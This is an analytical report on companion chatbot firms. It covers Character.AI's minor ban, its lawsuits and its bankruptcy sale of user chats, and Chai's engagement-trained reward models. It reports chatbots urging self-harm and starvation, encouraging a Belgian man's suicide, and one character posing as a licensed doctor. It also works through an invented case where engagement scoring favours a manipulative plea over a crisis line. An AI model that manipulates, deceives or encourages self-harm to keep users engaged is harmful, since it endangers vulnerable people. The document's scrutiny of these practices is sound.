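On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats by November 25. In these chats, the app's basic activity, the user types anything and the character replies. Until the deadline, the company limited minors' chat time, at first to two hours a day. Afterwards, minors could still make videos and use Stories, a feature that generates a scene from the characters and scenario the user picks. Kentucky alleges that Stories still showed minors violence and explicit relationships.

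To enforce a ban, the company has to find minors who have lied about their age. It said it had built its own age-estimation model and would combine it with outside tools, including those of Persona, a firm that checks selfies and identity documents. This kind of model estimates from an account's activity whether its owner is likely to be a minor. Most adults then never have to prove their age, which matters because the company gets part of its revenue from subscriptions. Adults whom the model flags by mistake have to go through a check or lose access, and some will leave.

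The company has to decide how readily the model should flag users as minors. Character.AI has not published its error rates, so the ones in this example are invented. If 1.2 million of 12 million users were minors, and the model caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults, it would miss 240,000 minors and send 540,000 adults to an age check. A stricter setting would catch more minors but also annoy more adults, who are the people still allowed to pay for chat.

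*60 Minutes* reported in December 2025 that researchers had gained access by giving a false age and had clicked past the suicide-prevention message. A new account gives an age-estimation model very little information, so a quick test like this shows the system at its weakest. But a determined 14-year-old could do the same, at least for a while. According to Bot Mutiny, state attorneys general later objected that the ban covered only minors the company identified and that a new owner could reverse it.

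In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, with other families. The settlement ended Garcia's case before trial, so no jury considered whether an app that holds a child's attention too well is defective.

### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, becoming the first state to bring a case over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state accuses the company and its founders of marketing the app as safe for children while knowing it wasn't, and of exploiting children's data. It wants $2,000 for each willful violation, plus the company's profits from the conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint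 Shows* (2026). A thousand violations would cost $2 million, less than a month of the company's subscription income in 2026. The threat becomes serious if a court counts each affected child or chat as a violation, or if other states file similar suits.

Character.AI replied that it was reviewing the allegations and that its limits on chat for under-18s went further than the law required, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). WKMS (2026), a Kentucky radio station, quotes the company's promise to "continue to defend our technology".

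Kentucky alleges that the defendants put rapid growth and future profits ahead of children's safety. Its evidence comes largely from public interviews with co-founder Noam Shazeer. In 2023 he explained why Google had not released LaMDA, a chatbot that both founders had worked on there. He said large companies worried about products that could say anything and had to weigh the risk against the possible gain. He thought a start-up could move faster, and he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". His remarks are good evidence that the founders knowingly took a risk that Google had declined. They are less useful for explaining the protections, because both founders were back at Google before Character.AI announced any of the four sets.

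Kentucky blacked out many details when it first filed the complaint, then filed an unredacted version in October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the unredacted version. In conversations that Kentucky dates to 2025, one character allegedly insulted a user who was unhappy about their appearance and urged them to stop eating. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025, a user complained to the company's help center that a character had mocked their mental illness and told them to kill themselves. The help center sent an automated reply promising to look into it.

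If the transcripts are genuine, the protections added in 2024 failed in those chats. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the conversations are unclear and that the filing doesn't give everyone's age, though Kentucky alleges that some were children. The company did not immediately comment, and Google repeated that it had no part in developing the app. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports trying the app that month and being unable to get similar replies. This is mildly reassuring about the app in late 2026, but one reporter's attempt can't rule out behavior that may appear in one in many thousands of conversations.

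The passages in Horwitz's account are chats and a customer's complaint. They include no messages between employees about growth, engagement, age checks or the size of the safety team, which would be much better evidence of motive. The account numbers are the most revealing internal data. Bot Mutiny reports, from a court notice that cites Kentucky's complaint, that people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 13, 2025, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. Kentucky also alleges that the company tracked usage by age group, including children under 13. So the company can hardly have thought that minors were rare among its users.

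Pennsylvania's action is smaller and concerns the characters that the company chose to keep in December 2024. On May 1, 2026, the state's medical board alleged that a character had presented itself as a licensed medical doctor, according to Bot Mutiny. Character.AI had relied on its disclaimer for such cases, which is cheap but does little good if the character claims to have a license.

### What excluding minors cost

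Character.AI's subscription revenue was at its highest in August 2026, ten months after the company announced its ban on minors. This doesn't show that the ban cost the company little, because more marketing and a new advertising business could have raised revenue by more than the ban reduced it.

No count of users before and after the ban is available, so the number of minors who left has to be estimated from account data. About 10% of the US accounts had a declared age under 18. If the same share of active users worldwide were minors, and if the 12 million monthly users reported in 2026 were those who remained after the ban, then about 1.3 million minors left. At the 2026 averages of 44 cents in revenue and 58 cents in compute per monthly user, Character.AI would have lost about $0.6 million in revenue and saved about $0.8 million in compute each month.

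The true number of minors was surely higher, because many had entered a false age. At the other extreme, the ban might explain the entire drop from 20 million monthly users to 12 million. The company would then have lost $3.5 million in revenue and saved $4.6 million in compute each month. That is hard to believe, since average monthly compute spending fell by only about $3 million between 2025 and 2026, and the switch to cheaper models presumably accounts for part of that. The 20 million figure is also doubtful, because Kentucky took it from a third-party statistics site.

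In both cases the ban reduced the monthly loss, but only because the calculation treats minors as average users. They may have chatted more than adults, which would increase the savings. They may also have subscribed less often, since many children have no payment card, although Setzer did pay. The company also had to build or buy age checks and develop new features for teenagers, which offset the savings. Some adults probably left when the system asked them for identification. Their number can't be estimated from angry posts, because people who complain about an app often keep using it.

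The ban probably cost Character.AI more in future revenue than in current revenue. A 16-year-old who likes the app could become a paying adult two years later, and teenagers bring their friends. But by October 2025, the company could no longer count on user growth to attract investors, and each minor on the app was a possible plaintiff. Character.AI may have imposed the ban then partly because teenagers were worth less to the business than in 2023.

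### Legal pressure or a young company catching up

The timing is the best argument that lawsuits produced the protections. Both of Character.AI's 2024 announcements came on the day one of that year's two suits was filed or in the three days after. A day picked at random from that year had about a 2% chance of falling in those periods. The order of the measures also supports this explanation. Character.AI began with notices and disclaimers that hardly affected anyone's use of the app, and it removed minors from its main feature only after five family suits and a federal inquiry.

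Building and testing a separate language model takes more than three days, so work on the December version must have begun before the Texas families sued. Work on at least some of the October measures must also have begun before Garcia sued, and the company's October post said it had "recently put" the pop-up in place. Companies often hear of a lawsuit in advance, from lawyers' letters or reporters' questions, so the threat of Garcia's suit may have started the work. Or the work may already have been under way, and the suit determined only when the company announced it.

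The company's defenders can point out that its product had been public for two years when Garcia sued, that it had hired a head of trust and safety that year, and that it released Parental Insights on schedule. The company said its ban on open-ended chat went beyond its legal duties. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) also calls the restrictions voluntary, but as a criticism.

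A shortage of time or money could well explain why age estimation took until 2025, but it doesn't explain the delay in adding the pop-up, because a list of phrases that triggers a crisis message would have cost a tiny fraction of the compute bill. The company could have had one at launch. The change of management makes the reason for the delay harder to identify, since the founders' successors may have cared more about safety, or they may have had to deal with lawsuits that the founders never faced.

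Legal pressure probably explains when the company announced its protections and why it eventually excluded minors. It is a weaker explanation for the separate model, which may have been in development for months. Internal records could settle much of this. Dated engineering plans would show when work on each protection began, and emails would show when managers first learned of the two deaths and of the families' plans to sue. A finished pop-up that sat unused until October 2024 would be strong evidence against the company, while a long backlog of safety work, with requests for more staff that managers approved, would support it.

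The most useful records would be the results of product tests. Consumer apps usually try a change on some users and measure its effect on retention before releasing it to everyone. If Character.AI did this with the hourly notice or the model for minors, it knows how much each one reduced use. If managers saw a drop and delayed the release because of it, they were putting engagement ahead of children's safety. Releasing the protection despite the drop would give them a good answer to Kentucky's claim about their motives.

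## Character.AI: what bankruptcy did to claims, safety promises and user data

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Everyone with an unpaid claim against it, including any family still seeking damages and any state seeking penalties, then had to wait with its other creditors to be paid. The filing also put the app and years of private chats up for sale. The fate of the claims matters for safety because a company decides how much to spend on preventing harm partly by how much that harm would cost it.

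### Who gets paid, and what a buyer can leave behind

A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. States can usually continue cases that enforce consumer protection law, such as Kentucky's, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy.

US law ranks a bankrupt company's creditors. Lenders with collateral are paid first, up to the value of that collateral. Next come the costs of the bankruptcy, such as lawyers, bankers and bills the company runs up after filing, and then a few favored debts, such as some taxes and recent wages. Ordinary creditors divide what remains in proportion to their claims, and shareholders get something only if those creditors are paid in full. A family with an injury claim is an ordinary creditor, with the same rank as an unpaid software supplier, though it may also be able to collect from the company's liability insurance. State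 penalties can rank below the claims of ordinary creditors.

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets with a judge's approval before creditors vote on a plan for paying them. Character Technologies wanted to sell "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, the old company keeps its debts, and creditors seek payment from the proceeds. A family whose child was harmed in 2024 can claim a share of the proceeds but generally can't sue the new owner, who is liable only for what the app does after the sale.

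This can help the families, although it sounds unfair to them. Few buyers would bid much for an app that came with an unknown number of lawsuits, and a low price would leave less for everyone with a claim.

### From the petition to the auction

Character.AI sold itself in two parts. Disney had signed a services agreement with the company on September 18, before the bankruptcy filing, and on October 13 became the "stalking horse", the bidder whose offer sets a minimum for the auction. It offered $20 million for certain of the company's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of its technology. The license covers training and safety code but not user data or finished models, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

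That left the app, the brand, the models and the chats. On November 14 the company named an opening bidder for them, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed one day earlier. The bidder would pay $10 million in cash and take over some liabilities, and it would receive a $350,000 fee if someone else won, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the bidder only on condition that the company name the backer, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* reports (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

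At the auction on December 1, Smirks and Pangs raised its offer to $24.7 million in cash. Other consideration brought the total to over $32 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Immersive Holdings, the backup bidder, had offered $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration. Disney won its part for the original $20 million. The company announced both results on December 2.

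The cash price equals about $2 for each of the app's 12 million monthly users, or less than five months of revenue at August's rate. As of December 6 the judge had not approved either sale, and the hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8. The company expects to complete both around December 31.

There may be more money for creditors than one would expect. The company had $59.4 million in the bank when it filed, and the two sales would add $44.7 million in cash, or less if Disney paid some of its share in advance. If the company kept losing $8–9 million a month until the end of December, it would have a little over $80 million left before lawyers' and bankers' fees. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026), a news summary, reports that the company estimates its liabilities at $50–100 million.

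Ordinary suppliers could recover most of what the company owes them, unless there are also large injury claims. If $75 million remained after fees, ordinary debts came to $50 million, and courts recognized another $500 million in injury claims, each creditor would get about 14 cents on the dollar. (The $500 million figure is invented, and the example ignores collateral and insurance.) The families would share about $68 million, leaving $432 million of their claims unpaid.

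### The chats as an asset

The data includes chat histories from the app's 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of which are registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), it also includes IP addresses, other metadata and the risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Those scores presumably came from safety work, since a company needs some way to identify users in danger. But they also form a list of vulnerable people, which a later owner could use for other purposes.

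Under bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids passing on personal information can sell it only in line with that policy, or with the judge's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise. The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general quoted a line from the same policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

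The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee also quoted a chatbot describing itself as "a safe, confidential space". A chatbot's assurance may not bind the company, but a user is far more likely to have read it than the policy. On October 30 the judge declined to require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one. By November 18 he had ordered the appointment, and the Trustee had chosen Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

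### What the states asked for and what they got

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions on safety, age checks and privacy for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. They wanted users to be able to have their data deleted and the commercial use of chats to be limited, according to Radar Digital's *Character.AI* (2026). The standard contract the company filed for bidders on November 5 contained none of the nine conditions, Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

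The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 went further, though mostly for the buyer's benefit. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes new promises by Character Technologies about user consent, age checks and minors, all of which expire when the sale closes. The buyer made no commitments on privacy or safety. The contract also required a court order that would move the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", clear the buyer of liability for earlier "user interactions", and impose no duties on the buyer it hadn't accepted. Because the contract didn't include the states' conditions, the judge's order was the obvious place to put them, but the last of these terms would let the buyer refuse them.

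On November 23 a larger coalition, now 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats people had written as minors, and that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion chatbot laws require. They pointed out that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data, and that the only employee it had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer. The buyer did not have to hire anyone from what remained of the safety team. The states asked the judge to reject the terms or, at a minimum, to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

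Character.AI replied when it announced the auction result, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer" and said the information was being transferred so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It said the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, would not receive under-18 users' accounts or any associated data. It also said the buyer was "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI.

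The company has a fair point about continuity, since many adults would be upset to lose years of conversation with a character. Leaving out minors' accounts is also a concession, and the states probably deserve the credit for it. But like the ban on open-ended chat, it covers only the minors the company has identified. The states also wanted to protect anything a user wrote as a minor, whereas the company's announcement refers to "accounts of under-18 users", which may well not protect a 19-year-old's chats from the age of 16. If the ages of the 2.1 million minors counted in March 2025 were spread evenly from 13 to 17, more than a third of them will be adults by the end of 2026. The announcement also doesn't cover what will happen to the data that stays behind.

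The buyer's commitment is a sentence in a press release. It would be much easier to enforce if the judge wrote it into the sale order.

### The judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why the limit on what a company can pay affects its behavior long before any bankruptcy. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care about the part of a possible harm that exceeds its assets:

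company's expected loss = probability of harm × the smaller of (harm, assets)

If a company has $50 million in assets and a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm, its expected loss is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. Its users' expected harm is 10% of $500 million, or $50 million. A $20 million precaution that removed the risk entirely would be well worth it for users, but the company would be spending $20 million to save itself $5 million. Any such precaution that costs between $5 million and $50 million is worth it for users but not for the company.

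Cheaper precautions are still worth taking, even for a company that can't pay for the harm. Shavell also showed that the problem is milder when a company is liable only if it was negligent, because reasonable care then removes its liability. If reasonable care costs $4 million, the company in the example will pay for it to avoid an expected loss of $5 million.

The argument only partly explains Character.AI's safety decisions. A crisis pop-up costs almost nothing next to $5 million, and doubling the safety team would have cost perhaps $2–4 million a year in salaries. A company with these incentives should have added the pop-up at launch and would at least have considered the larger team. The argument better explains why the company excluded minors so late. Excluding them in 2023 would have slowed the user growth on which its funding depended, so it could easily have cost more than the company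 expected to lose in court.

The timing also fits the theory poorly. Character.AI introduced its strictest protection in October 2025, a year before it went bankrupt, but if care depended only on assets, the company should have become less careful as its money ran out. By that October, the probability of having to pay had risen, which in the formula can outweigh a fall in assets, and the lawsuits were also driving investors away. In 2022 the founders may have put the chance of a disaster far below 10%, in which case no amount of assets would have made them careful.

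### Those with more to lose

The people and companies around Character.AI were much richer than it was. Investors in 2023 could lose only the $150 million they had put in, because shareholders aren't normally liable for a company's debts. Google's $2.7 billion deal, which mostly benefited shareholders, came two months before the first family sued over a child's death. Whatever the deal's purpose, a sum many times larger than the 2026 sale price was now beyond the reach of anyone who could sue only the company.

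Creditors can sometimes recover payments that a company made to its owners while it was insolvent, or that left it with too little money to operate. The federal rule covers only the two years before the filing, so it doesn't apply to Google's deal, which was made 26 months before. State laws often allow four years, but the creditors would still have to show that Character.AI was insolvent or left with too little money in 2024, even though it operated for two more years.

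Google's behavior fits Shavell's argument quite well. With an enormous business to protect, it held back its LaMDA chatbot. It later licensed Character.AI's technology without buying the company, which left the app's liabilities with Character.AI. The families sued Google anyway, and it joined the January 2026 settlements. This complicates the argument, because the families weren't limited to what Character.AI could pay. But a rich partner's money makes an app safer only if the partner expects to be liable and has a say in how the app works, and Google denied any part in developing Character.AI's app.

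The founders could have lost their personal fortunes only if a court held them personally responsible, as Kentucky is asking. A founder who put the chance of that at 5% would have counted the possible loss at only a twentieth of its full amount.

The sale recreates the same problem. Smirks and Pangs is a new company, wholly owned by Octave's fund. If the app harms someone in 2027, the fund can probably lose only what it has invested, which so far is somewhat less than the $50 million in the example.

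### Insurance, personal liability and conditions on sales

One remedy is to require companion app companies to carry liability insurance. If the 10% risk in the example is annual, full cover would cost at least $50 million a year, or nearly four-fifths of Character.AI's revenue at its August 2026 rate. A precaution that cut the risk to 1% could lower the premium to about $5 million, saving the company about $45 million a year. Without insurance, the same precaution would be worth less than $5 million to the company.

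Compulsory insurance works only if insurers can tell which precautions reduce the risk. They have few claims against chatbot companies to learn from, and the settlement amounts are mostly private. An insurer that charged careful and careless companies the same price would make things worse, because an insured company no longer risks even its own $50 million. Compulsory insurance would also close many of the smallest apps, which some would count as a benefit, since a developer who has earned $80,000 in total can't pay for much cover.

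If founders or partners are liable, their assets can be used to pay claims as well as the company's. The company's bankruptcy doesn't automatically protect them. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a Chapter 11 plan can't cancel claims against people outside the bankruptcy unless the claimants agree. But a partner that fears liability may avoid having a say over the app, and then it can't make the app safer. Tying liability to actual control, or to profits taken out of the company, would avoid some of this problem.

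Conditions on a sale come too late to prevent the original harm, but the buyer has to accept them to get the judge's approval. They can lower the price, leaving less for creditors, including the families. The Character.AI auction suggests this cost may be small. The cash bid rose from $10 million to $24.7 million even though the final deal excluded minors' accounts. The increase was probably due mainly to a competing bidder, and the minors' accounts, which could no longer use open-ended chat, were worth little to a buyer who wanted to run the app.

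*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) called for the court to go further and pause the sale until it knew how the company had obtained its data and built its models. If the company had no right to collect some of the chats, it arguably has no right to sell them or a model trained on them. But the app loses $8–9 million a month, about a third of its cash sale price, so each month of delay uses up money that would otherwise go to the creditors.

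## Chai: training chatbots to hold users' attention

Chai has about a sixth as many employees as Character.AI had before its bankruptcy and says it earns more money. William Beauchamp and his sister started building the app in Cambridge, England, in 2020, and the company later moved to Palo Alto, California. Users chat with characters written by other users, as on Character.AI. Chai makes money from subscriptions and from ads shown to free users. Its staff have published papers on how they train chatbots to keep people talking, with formulas and test results, which companion app companies rarely do.

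### Revenue and safety staff

Chai's revenue figures come from its own press releases. In March 2025 the company announced revenue of more than $30 million a year and said it had 12 employees, "all engineers". In February 2026 CHAI (2026) reported $68 million. PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a July press release written as an interview with Beauchamp, gives more than $100 million and a team of around 15. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* gives about $40 million, which is probably out of date.

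Chai's figures are annual recurring revenue, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Calculated the same way, Character.AI's best month comes to $64 million a year. Character.AI's chief executive gave his numbers under oath, while Chai's were for customers and investors. In April 2026, Chai estimated its own value at $2.4 billion, or 30 times its revenue at the time (CHAI, 2026). A valuation that high assumes that revenue will grow fast, so Chai has a strong reason to avoid anything that would slow growth.

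Even so, Chai doesn't want every user to chat as much as possible. In January 2026 it blocked free chat in 22 countries, including India, Pakistan and Egypt. Beauchamp said rising compute costs made this necessary to keep serving users who "pay their way" (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Ads in the United States, Europe, Canada and Japan still earned enough to cover free chat there. In April the company hid messages more than 14 days old, then promised to restore them after reviewing its storage costs, PiunikaWeb reports. Beauchamp also said a limit on messages was coming. In its marketing, CHAI (2026) sought "high-value, highly engaged users".

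The best figures on safety staff come from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which required four companion app companies to answer questions about July to September 2025. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai reported 6.5 people working on trust and safety. That number includes contractors, as well as engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on trust and safety. If all 6.5 were full-time and cost $200,000 each (an invented figure), Chai would have been spending $1.3 million a year on them, about 2% of the revenue it reported in February 2026.

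Character.AI reported 37 people, including 11 contract moderators. The other 26 are more than twice the ten or so employees it had mentioned to *Wired* that year. At the company's average 2026 pay, those 26 would cost about $0.75 million a month, or 14% of its revenue in its best month. That cost is roughly double the top of the range based on the court papers. Both percentages are rough, but the gap is wide enough to count against the idea that companion app companies neglect safety only when they lack money. Chai had few people on safety even though its revenue was growing quickly. Its profits would be a better guide to what it could afford, but they are unknown.

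### How the 2023 method works

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how Chai chose its chatbot's replies at the time. They started with GPT-J, a freely available language model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made the model's replies bland.

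They then needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Other developers paid people to rank replies, which is slow and expensive. Chai used what its users did next. In a conversation with *N* chatbot replies, the label for reply number *i* is

*yᵢ* = 1 if *N* − *i* ≥ *K*, and 0 otherwise

Here *N* − *i* is the number of messages the user sent after that reply, and *K* is a threshold that the company chooses. With *K* = 2 and ten replies, the first eight count as engaging and the last two don't. (The formula printed in the paper puts one reply in both groups, so this version follows the explanation in its text.)

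The next step is to train a reward model, a second and much smaller language model that predicts the label:

*R*(*rᵢ*) = probability that *yᵢ* = 1, given the reply *rᵢ* and the conversation so far

Whenever a user sends a message, the chatbot writes four candidate replies. The reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest *R*. This selection process doesn't change the chatbot itself.

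Raising the number of candidate replies from four to eight lengthened conversations by another 6.9%, and raising it to 16 lengthened them by 13.6%. But each doubling doubled the cost of generating replies, and deliberately delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%. Chai stayed with four candidates, so compute costs limited how engaging it made the chatbot.

The researchers also tried other labels. Chai's users can press a button to get a different reply, and a second reward model learned to predict when they would not press it. A third predicted when the user would both continue the conversation and not press the button. Star ratings were less useful. Training on four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. About 84% of ratings were four stars, the maximum, so the ratings carried little information.

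### What the tests found

Chai tested each reward model by randomly assigning its users to a chatbot with the reward model or to the same chatbot without it. A short test of at least 12 hours and 20,000 sessions measured mean conversation length, the average number of messages users sent per conversation. Chai then put the most promising models through a 30-day test, with at least 10,000 new users in each group, to measure how many were still using the app at the end.

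This table gives the results of a 30-day test of three reward models, as changes from the chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users (a hypothetical figure) would otherwise have still been using Chai on day 30, the best reward model would have raised that to 13%.

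The reward model that prolonged conversations the most had the lowest user retention of the three. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the first row is well below both. Some replies apparently keep people talking without being enjoyable enough to bring them back. A company that depends on subscriptions should care more about whether users return than about how long each conversation lasts.

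Training the reward model on ten times as many labeled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while giving it ten times as many parameters added five. An app with millions of users collects such data for free, and a small competitor can't easily buy it.

The paper reads like an unfinished draft. Some results are still the placeholder "X%", and the largest increase in conversation length is 70% in the abstract but 54% in the text. The retention results are complete and have margins of error, so they are probably sound, but only Chai could check them.

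*Blending Is All You Need*, a 2024 paper, describes Chai's later approach of combining several smaller models in one conversation. It still evaluates chatbots by retention and engagement, and calls engagement the "main objective function". By early 2025 the company was trying out more than 100 models a week, many of them from outside developers, according to *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, an episode of the podcast Latent Space. In 2025 Chai told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that it was still training models on its users' past chats.

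### Three replies to a distressed user

Suppose a user who has been role-playing for an hour writes that they feel hopeless and see no reason to go on. The chatbot generates three candidate replies. Reply A gives a crisis line number and urges the user to call someone now. Reply B begs the user to stay and says nobody else understands them. Reply C offers some sympathy and goes back to the story.

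In the table, *R* is the predicted chance that the user sends at least two more messages. *H* is another model's estimate of the chance that the reply would harm someone in distress. All the numbers are invented.

| Reply | *R* | *H* | *R* − 0.5*H* | *R* − *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crisis line | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.39 | **0.38** |
| B: plea to stay | **0.80** | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C: sympathy, then the story | 0.65 | 0.30 | **0.50** | 0.35 |

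A score based only on continued conversation ranks B first and the crisis line last, because the labels don't distinguish a user who closes the app to phone a friend from one who closes it out of boredom. In both cases, the last reply counts as a failure.

A safety penalty subtracts some multiple of *H* from the score. With a multiple of 0.5, the app sends C, which is less harmful than B but gives the user no help. The app sends A only when the multiple is above about 0.9. A filter, which discards every reply whose *H* exceeds a limit, must also be strict to select A. A limit of 0.5 removes B but lets C through, while a limit of 0.2 leaves only A. If none of the candidates mentions a crisis line, no penalty or filter can add one, so the company needs a fixed message or a separate model for such moments.

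Sending A instead of B halves the predicted chance that this user continues, from 0.80 to 0.40. But if one message in 500 comes from someone in this state, Chai's average score falls by only 0.0008 from 0.80, or about 0.1%. Most of Chai's tests of conversation length had margins of error of one to three percentage points, so the company could not have detected the loss.

The tests would also fail to detect the harm, since a chatbot that sent B to every distressed user would score very slightly better on average. This seems a more likely explanation for poor crisis handling at an engagement-driven company than a deliberate decision to save money. By contrast, penalizing replies that many users like, such as sexual or clingy ones, would noticeably lower the average score.

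Chai has measured how making its chatbot safer affects retention. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023) reports that further training on safe literature raised 30-day retention by 13.8%. A model that Chai tuned to users' suggestions was less safe but raised retention more, by 27.6%. Adding a filter for unsafe replies to that model increased the gain to 34.5%, which in this test seems to have been enough to cover the filter's cost.

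The gains in that paper are suspiciously regular. They rise in steps of about 6.9 points (13.8, 20.6, 27.6 and 34.5), as they would if Chai had calculated them from heavily rounded retention rates or a small number of returning users. The filter's benefit is only one step, so it may mean little. Retention was highest at a middling level of safety, between about 62% and 70% on the paper's scale. If that holds more generally, a company that makes its chatbot safer to keep its users will stop well short of the safest version. A safety score for individual replies also doesn't measure whether somebody is becoming dependent on the app.

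### The death in Belgium

In March 2023, the month Chai's engagement paper appeared, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversation with Eliza, a Chai chatbot. His widow believed he would still be alive if not for those conversations, according to La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023). Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* reports that he was in his thirties, had two young children and had become very anxious about climate change.

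La Libre's journalists read his chat logs. According to The Markup's summary of the logs (2023), he came to believe that Eliza could solve the climate crisis and offered to sacrifice himself if it would look after the planet. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged him and promised that they would live together "in paradise". De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) reports that journalists at another Belgian newspaper tried the same technology and found that it could encourage suicide.

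Nobody has shown that training for engagement produced those replies. It isn't clear which version of the model the man used, and a chatbot trained on novels might promise paradise even without a reward model. But Thomas Rialan, a co-author of the engagement paper, told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J, because Chai itself had tuned the model to be "more emotional, fun and engaging".

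After the news broke, Chai added a message pointing users to a hotline when they mentioned suicide. Beauchamp compared it to the help text on Twitter and Instagram. Such a message costs little, and Chai clearly added it because of the publicity about the death. It also worked badly. Futurism's *Appalling Tragedy* reports that Vice's journalists tested the app after the change and quickly got Eliza to produce harmful content about suicide again.

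In June 2023 Chai published *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, which covers safeguarding content, keeping the system stable, and making its operation transparent and traceable. More than two years later, the regulator eSafety concluded that in mid-2025 Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chai's answers to the regulator don't quite fit this conclusion. It said that when its classifiers flagged such a message, a different model took over and offered "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Perhaps that model only sometimes mentioned a source of help. eSafety relied on written answers and did not test the app, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

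Chai also described something close to the safety penalty in the example above. During training, it used a "Family Friendly Score" to "penalize toxic outputs" and a reward model to keep the chatbot from producing self-harm content, pornography and child abuse material. Chai has not made public how heavily it weighs safety against engagement, and the example shows how much that weighting matters.

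From July to September 2025, Chai confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm, compared with 642 at Character.AI. Chai has fewer users, but its low count may also mean that reporting a problem was difficult, and the company has upgraded its reporting system since the regulator questioned it. In February 2026, almost three years after La Libre's story, Chai announced a classifier that scans conversations for suicidal thoughts, and said its chatbots should point users towards helplines, professionals or people they trust.

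### Regulators and app stores

Chai took no action in mid-2025 when it found users below its minimum age, according to eSafety. It relied on app-store ratings and users' own statements of their age. TechDash's *Chai AI Announces Upcoming Rollout of Apple and Google Age Verification APIs* describes a plan to use the age checks built into Apple's and Google's systems, which should cost Chai less than running its own.

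In Australia, Chai took the more expensive step of ending free chat, which it told the regulator applied "as of March 8th, 2026". The next day, most of Australia's new rules on keeping sexual and self-harm content away from children came into force, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach. A paywall works as a crude age check because many children have no way to pay, but it also loses the advertising income from free adult users. Chai had already used paywalls in countries where ads earned too little to cover the cost of chat, but Australia was probably not one of them, because advertisers pay well to reach people in rich countries. In that case, Chai gave up profitable users there to reduce its legal risk.

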